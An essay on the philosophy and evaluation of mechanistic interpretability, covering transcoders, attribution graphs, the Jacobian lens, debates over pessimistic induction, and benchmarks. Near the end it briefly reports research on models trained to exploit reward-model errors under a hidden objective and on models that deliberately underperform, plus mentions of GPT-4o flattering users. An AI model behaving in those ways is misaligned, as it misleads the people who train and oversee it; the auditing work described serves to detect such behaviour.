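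The sparsity penalty encourages this, because one special feature can replace three ordinary ones. A simplified version shows what goes wrong. The network should return three non-negative numbers unchanged. Suppose the transcoder's special feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), adds its value to all three outputs. Each ordinary feature subtracts the other two numbers from its own number, as in ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), so that it stays off when the special feature is on.

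| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Active transcoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If inputs like the last one are rare in training, the transcoder looks accurate and very sparse. Its graph for (1, 1, 1) would show one feature that recognises the whole list, although the network makes three separate calculations.

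Olah notes that transcoders can diverge only so far from the real network, because they have to match it at every layer and not just at the end. Two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same program. But this example has only one layer, and the transcoder still used a different method.

### Testing for a mismatch

A small change to the input can expose the mismatch. If the first number in (1, 1, 1) rises to 1.1, the network returns (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Olah suggests training transcoders to match these responses as well as the outputs. He calls this *Jacobian matching*, after the matrix that lists how each output responds to each input. In the toy network it removed the special feature, though some other features were still slightly off. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition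 blurs the responses, and presents the note as preliminary.

Once training was complete, Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both the original 18-layer model and the corrected substitute, then compared how the two responded. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

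Some agreement between the graph and such experiments is almost automatic. With attention frozen, suppressing feature A must reduce whatever A feeds directly, because the experimenter has removed A's contribution from the sum. It is more informative to test whether the effect then reaches later features and the answer, as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as 98 instead of 95.

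A more specific criticism is that cross-layer transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed by the machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this in a small network that computes a logical function by a known method. The penalty in Anthropic's training formula may explain the result. It depends on the combined length of all a feature's output directions, so adding a second output as large as the first increases that length by only 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41). Having an early feature write the final result directly can therefore incur a smaller penalty than activating another feature later.

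If this is a general tendency, a graph without an intermediate step is weak evidence that the model skips that step. A graph that includes the step is stronger evidence that the model uses it, especially if an intervention supports this. For example, Haiku seems to identify the state as Texas first when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento".

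### Idealised models

Scientists often learn from models they know are partly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. It predicts the pressure of a thin gas well but fails for a dense one, and physicists know which assumptions are responsible. Frozen attention is a similar idealisation, since researchers chose it deliberately and can often tell when it will matter. A feature in the substitute model that memorises a list the network never memorised is different, because nobody knows it is there until a test reveals it.

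Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. For example, x approximates sin x well near zero but poorly at x = 2. The comparison is a little generous, because a Taylor approximation also has the right slope at the chosen point, whereas the error terms guarantee only the right value. The perturbation tests have to establish whether the slopes agree, and so far the agreement is reasonable over short distances and poor over long ones.

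So a graph is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs its own test in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs this way. They call the method a "stepping stone" and expect to replace cross-layer transcoders with something better.

Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to use the method. Anthropic released open-source tools and applied them to two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind, Decode and Anthropic. Because Anthropic took part, this work is not fully independent.

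### Representations that a model could put into words

A year later, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that does not train a substitute. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model is ready to express in words. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later in the text. For layer ℓ they calculate

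J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

The average effect distinguishes directions that raise a word's score in general from those that raise it only in one context. If a direction raises the score for "France" by 3 in one of 1,000 prompts and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is 0.003. A direction that raises the score by 0.5 in every prompt has an average effect of 0.5.

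Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of vectors made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions. Without a limit on how many can be added, the directions could cover the whole space, because there are more tokens than dimensions. The authors admit that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. The lens's output was mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few it showed only the next token.

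The lens selects J-space directions for their effect on what the model says, so their effects on unspoken steps are more interesting. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. J-space patterns are smaller than other representations, so the amount removed is unlikely to explain this trouble.

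Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that if their account is right, and a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it behaves even when it doesn't say it. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the new concepts from its J-space largely reversed the improvement.

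Unlike a transcoder, the lens cannot memorise training examples, because it uses the real model's responses. But it replaces all the later layers with a single average, so it can show that "France" is available without showing how the model gets from "France" to "Paris". In its basic form, it also finds only concepts that fit in one token. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete.

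Their account may explain why Haiku described its arithmetic wrongly. They think models can report and reason with a small set of representations, while most processing happens outside that set. If the feature for 6 and 9 is outside the J-space, Haiku would have no ready way to mention it. But even a representation inside the J-space might not lead to an accurate report, because Haiku could produce the word "carry" without representing whether it had carried a digit.

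The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared store that many brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional resemblance, not a resemblance in the whole architecture, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with the team before publication and that the report changed partly in response. That makes them more like reviewers than independent testers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens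 on an open model, so outsiders can use the technique without access to Claude. But the claims about reasoning depend on the experiments that blocked the J-space, which are much harder to repeat than a reading from the lens.

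## What the record of replaced methods supports

Later tests made researchers less hopeful about saliency maps, single neurons and sparse autoencoders. By 2025, researchers were arguing about what this history means for newer methods such as attribution graphs. Pessimists expect the newer methods to disappoint too, realists think that successful explanations are probably true, and pragmatists prefer to ask which explanations are useful.

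### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that companies and research institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability for over a decade. They call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and give five examples. The last column of the table, which is not from their article, gives a rough judgment of whether each method had made successful new predictions before it disappointed.

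| Method | What went wrong, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott | Earlier predictive success |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (images that strongly excite a neuron) | Neurons respond to several unrelated things, and typical images are hard to read | Not by itself |
| Saliency maps | The maps barely changed when layers were random | Only for very small changes to the input |
| Labels for neurons in BERT, an early language model | A neuron's apparent meaning vanished on a different set of sentences | Not beyond the first set |
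| A circuit in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters | It took months to find and worked less well when the task's format changed slightly | Partial, on the original format |
| Sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent | Yes, for some individual latents |

Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to get fewer resources, but still some, and think that plans should assume it will fail. They prefer *representation engineering*, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. It doesn't require knowing how individual parts produce the patterns. Hendrycks's group uses this approach, and the article lists successes of representation engineering but none of its failures.

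We can rebuild their historical argument as a pessimistic induction:

1. Earlier methods seemed to reveal how networks work.
2. Later tests showed that they did not.
3. Current methods resemble the earlier ones in whatever made them fail.
4. So current methods probably do not reveal how networks work either.

Laudan needed theories that were successful but false, because he wanted to show that success is a poor sign of truth. Most of the examples in the table, however, are failures, which give us no reason to distrust an explanation that succeeds. Someone could accept all five examples and still believe that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board.

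The second premise is also too sweeping. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test, but plain gradients passed it. The list also leaves out the curve detectors, the Othello board and modular addition, where at least part of the original account has survived. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that these are small networks or simple tasks, and they warn that such work may not scale. But they would then be accepting that there are successes and disputing only their importance.

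A pessimist could find examples closer to Laudan's among those successes. Edits based on the nonlinear account of the Othello board worked, and the matrix account of card shuffles explained most of the variance in the network's scores. Both accounts were wrong about something important, although later researchers kept part of each.

### Is there anything short enough to find?

Hendrycks and Hiscott give a reason why the failures should continue, which the third premise requires. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so a paragraph of less than a kilobyte that explained the whole model would be at least a billion times smaller. If such a paragraph existed, they argue, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. Summaries also tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

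This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. But most published circuits explain a single behaviour, which can have a short and true explanation even if the whole model doesn't. The point about rare cases is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to certify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because their explanation can't leave anything out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism, arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels and the lowest is not more real than the others. Meteorologists explain that rain forms when moist air rises and cools and its water vapour condenses, which describes a mechanism without tracing molecules. So the comparison counts against explaining every behaviour neuron by neuron,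 but not against looking for mechanisms.

### Potts's reply to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to several arguments of this kind. He wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, but his later verdict on Cammarata's essay shows that he does not support their work uncritically.

He disputes the view that explanations of complex systems must become uselessly complex themselves. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This argument is only partly convincing, because people did not design what the networks learned. But a researcher can rerun a network exactly, which no biologist can do with an animal.

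Potts also lists practical returns. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that "roughly nonexistent" is an exaggeration. However, Potts counts almost any careful study of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, including informal analysis, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise attempts to reverse-engineer mechanisms. Of his examples, induction heads most clearly fit their narrower definition.

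Potts adds that people once dismissed neural networks, number theory and information theory as irrelevant. This list includes only successes, so it is as selective as a list of failures. To learn anything from it, we would need to know how many dismissed fields stayed irrelevant.

Potts concedes a lot on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or mechanistic analysis played a part. Potts would therefore rely mainly on behavioural testing for now and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He agrees with Hendrycks about interpretability's record on safety but disagrees about its prospects.

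### The no-miracles argument for networks

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities. For example, the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed it is causal but not valid, because there is no ether. No direct test shows whether a feature in a network is real, so they adapt the no-miracles argument and use it twice.

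They begin with the network itself:

1. Trained networks make very accurate predictions about data they have not seen.
2. A network therefore plays a role like that of a scientific theory, which condenses past data and predicts new data.
3. This success would be a miracle if the network's representations corresponded to nothing in the world.
4. So they probably do correspond to something, and the network contains an explanation of its own behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the *ur-explanation*.

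They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network:

1. The explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer.
2. Experiments show that these activations are representations. They carry information about a property, the network uses that information, and an experimenter can make the network misrepresent the property by patching in other activations.
3. It would be a miracle if an explanation that did all this were far from the ur-explanation.
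4. So the researcher's explanation is probably close to the truth about the network.

We can tell whether interpretability has found the right mechanism only by whether the researcher's predictions succeed. A network's perfect score on a task doesn't show which mechanism it uses. For example, there are many ways to add two numbers correctly, and the network could be using any of them.

Even the conclusion about the world is open to doubt, because a model can track a phenomenon without sharing its structure, as Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's watermark may be accurate at the hospitals it was tested on, but even a perfect explanation of how it works would teach us nothing about lungs. Neither checking the network's predictions nor checking the explanation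 against the network compares the network's workings with those of the disease. This objection does not affect the argument about the researcher's explanation, because that explanation only has to be true of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this does not follow from their premises. Thousands of explanations of one tiny XOR network passed the field's usual criteria. Requiring explanations to match the network at every layer would exclude some of them, but explanations at different levels of detail could still all match.

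Their example of an explanation that plausibly meets the standard is the 2023 account of modular addition. Later researchers kept its frequencies but changed its description of how the neurons combine the two inputs. So even a very successful explanation can be wrong about a step, and, as selective realists hold, the no-miracles argument should make us confident only in the parts that produced the successful predictions.

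The argument also depends on how often wrong explanations pass the test. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed explanations are right and all 10 pass. If 5% of the wrong ones also pass, about 69% of the explanations that pass are right. If 80% of the wrong ones pass, that share falls to about 12%. Philosophers have no good way to estimate this rate of wrong explanations passing for science as a whole, but interpretability researchers can at least estimate it for a particular method by applying the method to networks that have learned nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the statistical thresholds in current use may be far too lenient.

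They also acknowledge that they think the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. A network might instead rely on "alien concepts", which are real and affect its output but which no person could grasp. They offer no argument that such concepts are rare, and Hendrycks and Hiscott, who take the opposing side, also call it an assumption that explanations will be human-sized. The no-miracles argument does not support the conjecture, because a feature can be real without being intelligible.

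### Do induction heads and French neurons exist?

Whether a finding counts as a success is sometimes unclear. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from 2023, a defender of the field cites induction heads and a neuron that fires on French text as evidence that models have real, understandable structure. The sceptics reply that there are no induction heads, in the sense of heads that this description explains well. They add that the "French neuron" might be doing something inexplicable that happens only in French text. They suspect that there are many such neurons, which can't all be doing the same thing, so the label may leave out much of what makes each one useful.

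Both sides try to help settle the matter by measuring how much of an attention head's contribution an explanation recovers. Suppose that replacing a head's output with its average raises the model's error by 0.10, and replacing the head with a program that only does induction raises it by 0.085. The program has recovered 15% of the head's contribution. The sceptics put the real figure at around 10% to 20%, partly on the basis of their own earlier experiments. The defender's best example is a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from copying earlier words when it shouldn't. An explanation of that head recovers 77% of its contribution, but a more specific version recovers only 30% to 40%.

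The sceptics think that an explanation of a large model needs to score about 99%. GPT-2 small already gets most of GPT-4's score on this measure, so an explanation of GPT-4 could score very well and still omit everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2 small. The defender finds this compelling but suspects that the experiment causes part of the shortfall in explanations' scores, because replacing one part of a network disturbs the others.

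The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what "exists" requires. The defender wants to show that models have more structure than random networks, and the sceptics accept this. Researchers have found heads that perform induction in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and these heads affect how well the models learn from their context. That is good evidence that induction is a real pattern in what some heads do. If the sceptics' estimate is right, induction is also a poor description of those heads' overall behaviour. As with "electrical fluid", we have to choose whether to call this a real thing badly described or a mistake. Anyone who counts successes and failures has to make this choice for every case, and the totals will depend on it.

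### Judging explanations by their use

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but within a time limit, and they then validate their findings on a proxy task.

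Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, was more effective than complex methods.

This change of strategy is weak evidence that the earlier explanations were false, because a team can believe that a circuit is real and still think that finding more circuits is too slow a way to make AI safer.

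Pragmatism also has a philosophical form, which Joshi and colleagues trace to William James and John Dewey. On this view, two explanations that lead to the same predictions and interventions are equivalent for practical purposes, and there is no need to rank them by truth. Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatist side in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They describe mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism that looks for "the one true explanatory algorithm", and would instead judge explanations by how well they support prediction, manipulation and control.

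Whether this is right depends on which predictions and interventions we mean. If two explanations predict the same result for every experiment that anyone could perform on a network, a realist loses little by treating them as equivalent. But explanations of real networks have usually been compared on only a few experiments, and they may predict different results for the next one, so we have a practical reason to find out which is right.

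Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection to Nanda's proposal. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the goal. Probes built from sparse autoencoders showed this kind of failure when they worked on familiar texts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. A pragmatist who wants methods to work in new situations therefore needs much of the evidence a realist would ask for.

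Others defend the older ambition. Leo Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers are finding increasingly simple circuits that pass rigorous tests of faithfulness, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. But many people who pursued understanding for its own sake found nothing as important.

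### How far the comparison with science holds

Laudan drew on several sciences over many centuries, whereas interpretability has perhaps a dozen major methods from little more than a decade. Overlapping groups of people developed many of these methods by studying the same few networks. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, Hendrycks and Hiscott's five examples would count as about 1.7 independent cases. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is unlikely to be small, partly because sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs all assume that activations are sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

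This makes the pessimist's count of past failures much weaker evidence, but it also suggests a better argument for pessimism. If the shared assumption is wrong, as the work on curved representations suggests it may be, every method that relies on it is in doubt, including the newest. We can test that assumption directly, without counting past failures.

Many of the replaced methods never predicted anything new, which helps the realist, because their failure is no counterexample to the claim that successful explanations are approximately true. As accounts of what a network bases its decisions on, saliency maps are more like the theory of the four humours than the theory of the ether, which did make successful new predictions. But this doesn't support a new method that has not yet made such predictions, however popular it is, since researchers were enthusiastic about saliency maps too.

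Laudan's list also consists of theories, while many of the items discarded in interpretability are tools. When astronomers replace a telescope, they don't conclude that the moons they saw through it are unreal. In the Othello work, researchers got a much better account from the same kind of tool, a linear probe, by changing the labels. So a replaced method should not automatically count as a refuted theory.

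The distinction isn't clean, because tools have theories built into them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and rarely active, and that anyone who uses a TopK version also assumes that few features are both weakly active and important. Realists can still defend a finding that has independent support, such as the latent for Arabic script, whose removal changed the model's predictions. They have much less reason to trust a whole dictionary when the only evidence for it comes from the method that produced it.

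Interpretability researchers can also observe more of what they study than earlier scientists could. They know every weight, and they can measure any activation and repeat any experiment exactly. This should help them catch mistakes sooner. The ether theory lasted for decades, but the randomisation test came only five years after the best-known early paper on saliency maps. Some of the field's rapid turnover may therefore reflect good testing, which helps the realist's case.

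But pessimists can use the same fact. Early physicists could blame their instruments, while interpretability researchers have every number in a network and still can't agree on what some very small networks are doing. More data might not help, because the difficulty is choosing a description. Experiments that are easy to run also test only the hypotheses someone has thought of. The V shape that Cammarata overlooked for years in neuron 4e:55 is a small example of the unconceived alternatives that worry Stanford.

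Finally, unlike electrons, the neural networks that researchers study have changed since 2015. Researchers sometimes abandon an account because nobody uses that kind of network any more, even though the account may still be true of it. This helps the realist defend past claims, but it also makes relying on present ones riskier, because a correct explanation of one network may not apply to its successor. If Cammarata's count is right, anyone who had generalised from the last layer of the original InceptionV1 would have been wrong about his retrained version.

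### Does the return to neurons count for either side?

The recent return to single neurons as units of analysis looks at first like further evidence for pessimism. Researchers gave up neurons for sparse features, and then some went back, which looks more like a cycle than steady progress towards the truth. If units of explanation fall in and out of favour like this, a unit's current popularity is weak evidence that it is correct.

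But the revival also weakens the pessimistic induction, which treats replaced methods as mistaken. Eighteenth-century chemists were right to reject their version of atomic theory, but matter does consist of atoms, and the theory later returned with much better evidence. Neurons, likewise, deserve more confidence now only if the evidence for them has improved. Some of that evidence has improved, because Shone and Dunlap tested their descriptions of neurons by switching the neurons off.

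The revived claim also differs from the abandoned one. Cammarata no longer describes 4e:55 as a detector for two unrelated things, and Shone and Dunlap describe neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. The revival does not refute the claim that networks represent features as directions, since every neuron in a transformer's MLP blocks writes a direction to the residual stream. Recording neurons only as "discarded" in 2022 and "restored" in 2026 would leave all of this out.

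## How progress in interpretability can be measured

Philosophers of science have proposed better ways to measure progress than counting discarded and restored methods. But they don't agree about what progress is, and interpretability researchers now have the same disagreement.

### Three accounts of scientific progress

On one account, science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. Karl Popper tried to define closeness to the truth in the 1960s. Roughly, he held that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it keeps all the other's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either adds a true one or drops a false one. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller separately proved that by this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. Philosophers still disagree about what should replace the definition. Interpretability researchers can partly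 avoid the problem, because they can build a network to run a chosen algorithm and check how much of that algorithm an interpretability method recovers.

Laudan proposed a different standard in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He held that scientists make progress when they solve more of the important problems and create fewer new difficulties, whether or not their theories are true. By this standard, the autoencoder latent that exposed stray question marks in a data set was a success. To apply the standard, someone still has to decide which problems are important.

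Imre Lakatos argued that scientists protect their central assumptions by adjusting less central ones. He called a research programme progressive if these adjustments lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away known failures. *Evaluating Explanations* compares this distinction to the difference between a model's scores on training and test data. The coset account of card shuffles does well by this standard because it led to the prediction that networks would improve if their ReLUs were replaced with absolute values. Enlarging an autoencoder's dictionary whenever features seem to be missing does less well, and *Evaluating Explanations* suggests that this habit may be ad hoc.

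### Networks with a known answer

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know what each part of such a network does, so they can check whether an interpretability method identifies it correctly. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks but badly on trained ones.

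Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised any difference between the results. Earlier researchers had swapped only the parts of the network assigned to a step in the program, so unassigned parts could still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its parts A, B and C all hold x. Only A is assigned to a step in the program, but the network outputs 3A + 2 + B − C. With x = 1, replacing A with 5 gives 17, as the program requires. Replacing B with 5 changes the output from 5 to 9, although B should have no effect. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped unassigned parts and penalised any resulting change in the output.

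Their collection contains 86 networks, and they used 16 of them to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a network's connections, and it scores well if it ranks those in the real circuit highest. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to remove. An earlier comparison had found no significant difference between the two, but it had mostly relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which might have been wrong.

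The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They kept training until every swap gave the right result, which left very small gradients and may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Setting unassigned parts to zero also changed some outputs, so the known answer is not quite complete. Gupta and colleagues think a method that fails on these tiny networks will not give faithful results on the largest models. That does not follow if the failure comes from small gradients, which ordinary networks may not have.

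*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, where nobody knows the full mechanism. One part of this Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores the circuits each method finds. It measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the gaps into one score, where 0 is perfect. On the name-completion task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, random circuits scored 0.72, while a method based on integrated gradients, the best overall, scored 0.02.

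The other part tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the 1 that a person carries when adding. If an experimenter runs a model on "17+25=" but replaces the carry value with the one from "30+47=", where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama-3.1 8B that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Trained directions | Single activations | Autoencoder latents |
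|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a multiple-choice science question | 88 | 85 | 74 |
| The position of that answer in the list | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| The carried 1 in an addition | 54 | 47 | 38 |

It is surprising that autoencoder latents did worse than single activations, because the single activations are numbers from the residual stream, whose axes have no special significance. The low scores for carrying could mean that the methods missed the variable, or that Llama doesn't carry a 1 at all. Anthropic's researchers found no carrying in the paths they traced in Haiku.

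The trained directions also have an advantage because researchers train them to succeed at the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. This problem grows as methods become more flexible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark improved substantially on this part with nonlinear methods. Sutter and colleagues had proved that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can make a network appear to follow almost any algorithm that gets the right answers. The higher scores could therefore mean that the entrants found the variables more accurately or that their maps did more of the computation. Testing on unfamiliar inputs helps to distinguish these explanations, and the benchmark's private test for name completion uses new names and objects.

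Mueller and colleagues say the results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress. The results do show that some methods for finding circuits are much better than others. They are less encouraging about units of explanation, since autoencoders performed worse than units that need no dictionary.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis produced this false result because it did not correct for the number of tests. If a researcher runs 1,000 tests on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will come out positive.

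In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose a safeguard for findings about networks. A researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and applies the same method to B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

One test compared a trained BERT model with 20 random copies. Linear probes could tell positive from negative film reviews well above chance in every layer of the trained model, but the results were not significantly better than in the random copies in any layer. For parts of speech, the results were significantly better only in the middle layers.

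The analogy with the salmon is loose because a random network contains information about its input, whereas a dead brain contains none about photographs. The probe correctly shows that sentiment can be read from a random network, but it would be a mistake to infer that training put it there.

Twenty random copies are also too few. Even if the trained network beats them all, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. A standard correction for testing BERT's 12 layers divides that threshold by 12, and reaching it would take at least 239 random copies. So the film-review result is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially as BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

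The choice of random network matters too. To test whether a Pythia model represents where places are, Méloux and colleagues compared it with a copy that had randomised layers but kept the trained word vectors. This comparison tests whether the trained layers add anything to what the word vectors already contain, and they did by the final layers.

For more elaborate explanations, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. Which explanation does best is then a matter of fact, and researchers can report how many others do equally well. The choice of questions still depends on what people want to know.

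### Blind audits

An audit tests whether a method helps people discover something they don't already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

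This design prevents the investigators from reading the expected answer into ambiguous evidence. But it does not isolate the value of interpretability, since the successful teams might have found the objective from the training data alone. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team without access. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that develops unintentionally.

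*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies auditing games to models that deliberately underperform. Such a test should include some normal models to measure false positives. If auditors flag 9 of 10 altered models but also 6 of 10 normal ones, 40% of the models they flag are normal.

### Standards for the argument

Other proposals are about how researchers should get from their evidence to an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list about a dozen "explanatory virtues" in *Evaluating Explanations*, which they believe make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most weight to simplicity, success with new observations, and being *hard to vary*. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

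log(probability of the data according to E) − complexity of E

Suppose an account of how GPT-2 completes names fails on certain sentences, and someone adds an exception for them. If the exception takes 20 bits to state but improves the fit by only 5, the total score (fit minus length) falls by 15 bits, and the original account is better. If the exception improves the fit by 30 bits, the score rises by 10, so the original account was not hard to vary.

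Even simplicity can be measured in more than one way. In the earlier example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder could use six latents, with two active at a time, or nine latents for the combinations, with one active at a time. The nine are simpler if we count active latents, but they take more bits to describe. Picking one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits, as does picking one of three colours and one of three shapes, but nine directions take more space to write down than six. The six are also the variables that generated the data. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that measuring description length in this way prevents undesired feature splitting.

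Most published explanations are in ordinary language and assign no probability to the data, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi have to rate methods by judgment rather than calculate scores from the formulas. For example, they rate circuits poorly for unification because researchers usually study each circuit separately. It is also unclear whether simple explanations of networks are more likely to be true, because nobody knows how strongly training favours simple mechanisms.

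Joshi and colleagues instead ask whether researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example:

1. *Association.* Do certain activations predict refusal?
2. *Intervention.* Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
3. *Counterfactual.* When a particular harmful prompt got through, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it?

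Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. A successful intervention shows that changing a layer affects refusals on the tested prompts, but not that the layer contains "the refusal mechanism", because other parts of the network might do the same job.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take 53.5% of 185 claims, as worded, to be stronger than the evidence. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention. Language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately with one another. Joshi and colleagues warn that the study measures wording, not the reliability of the findings.

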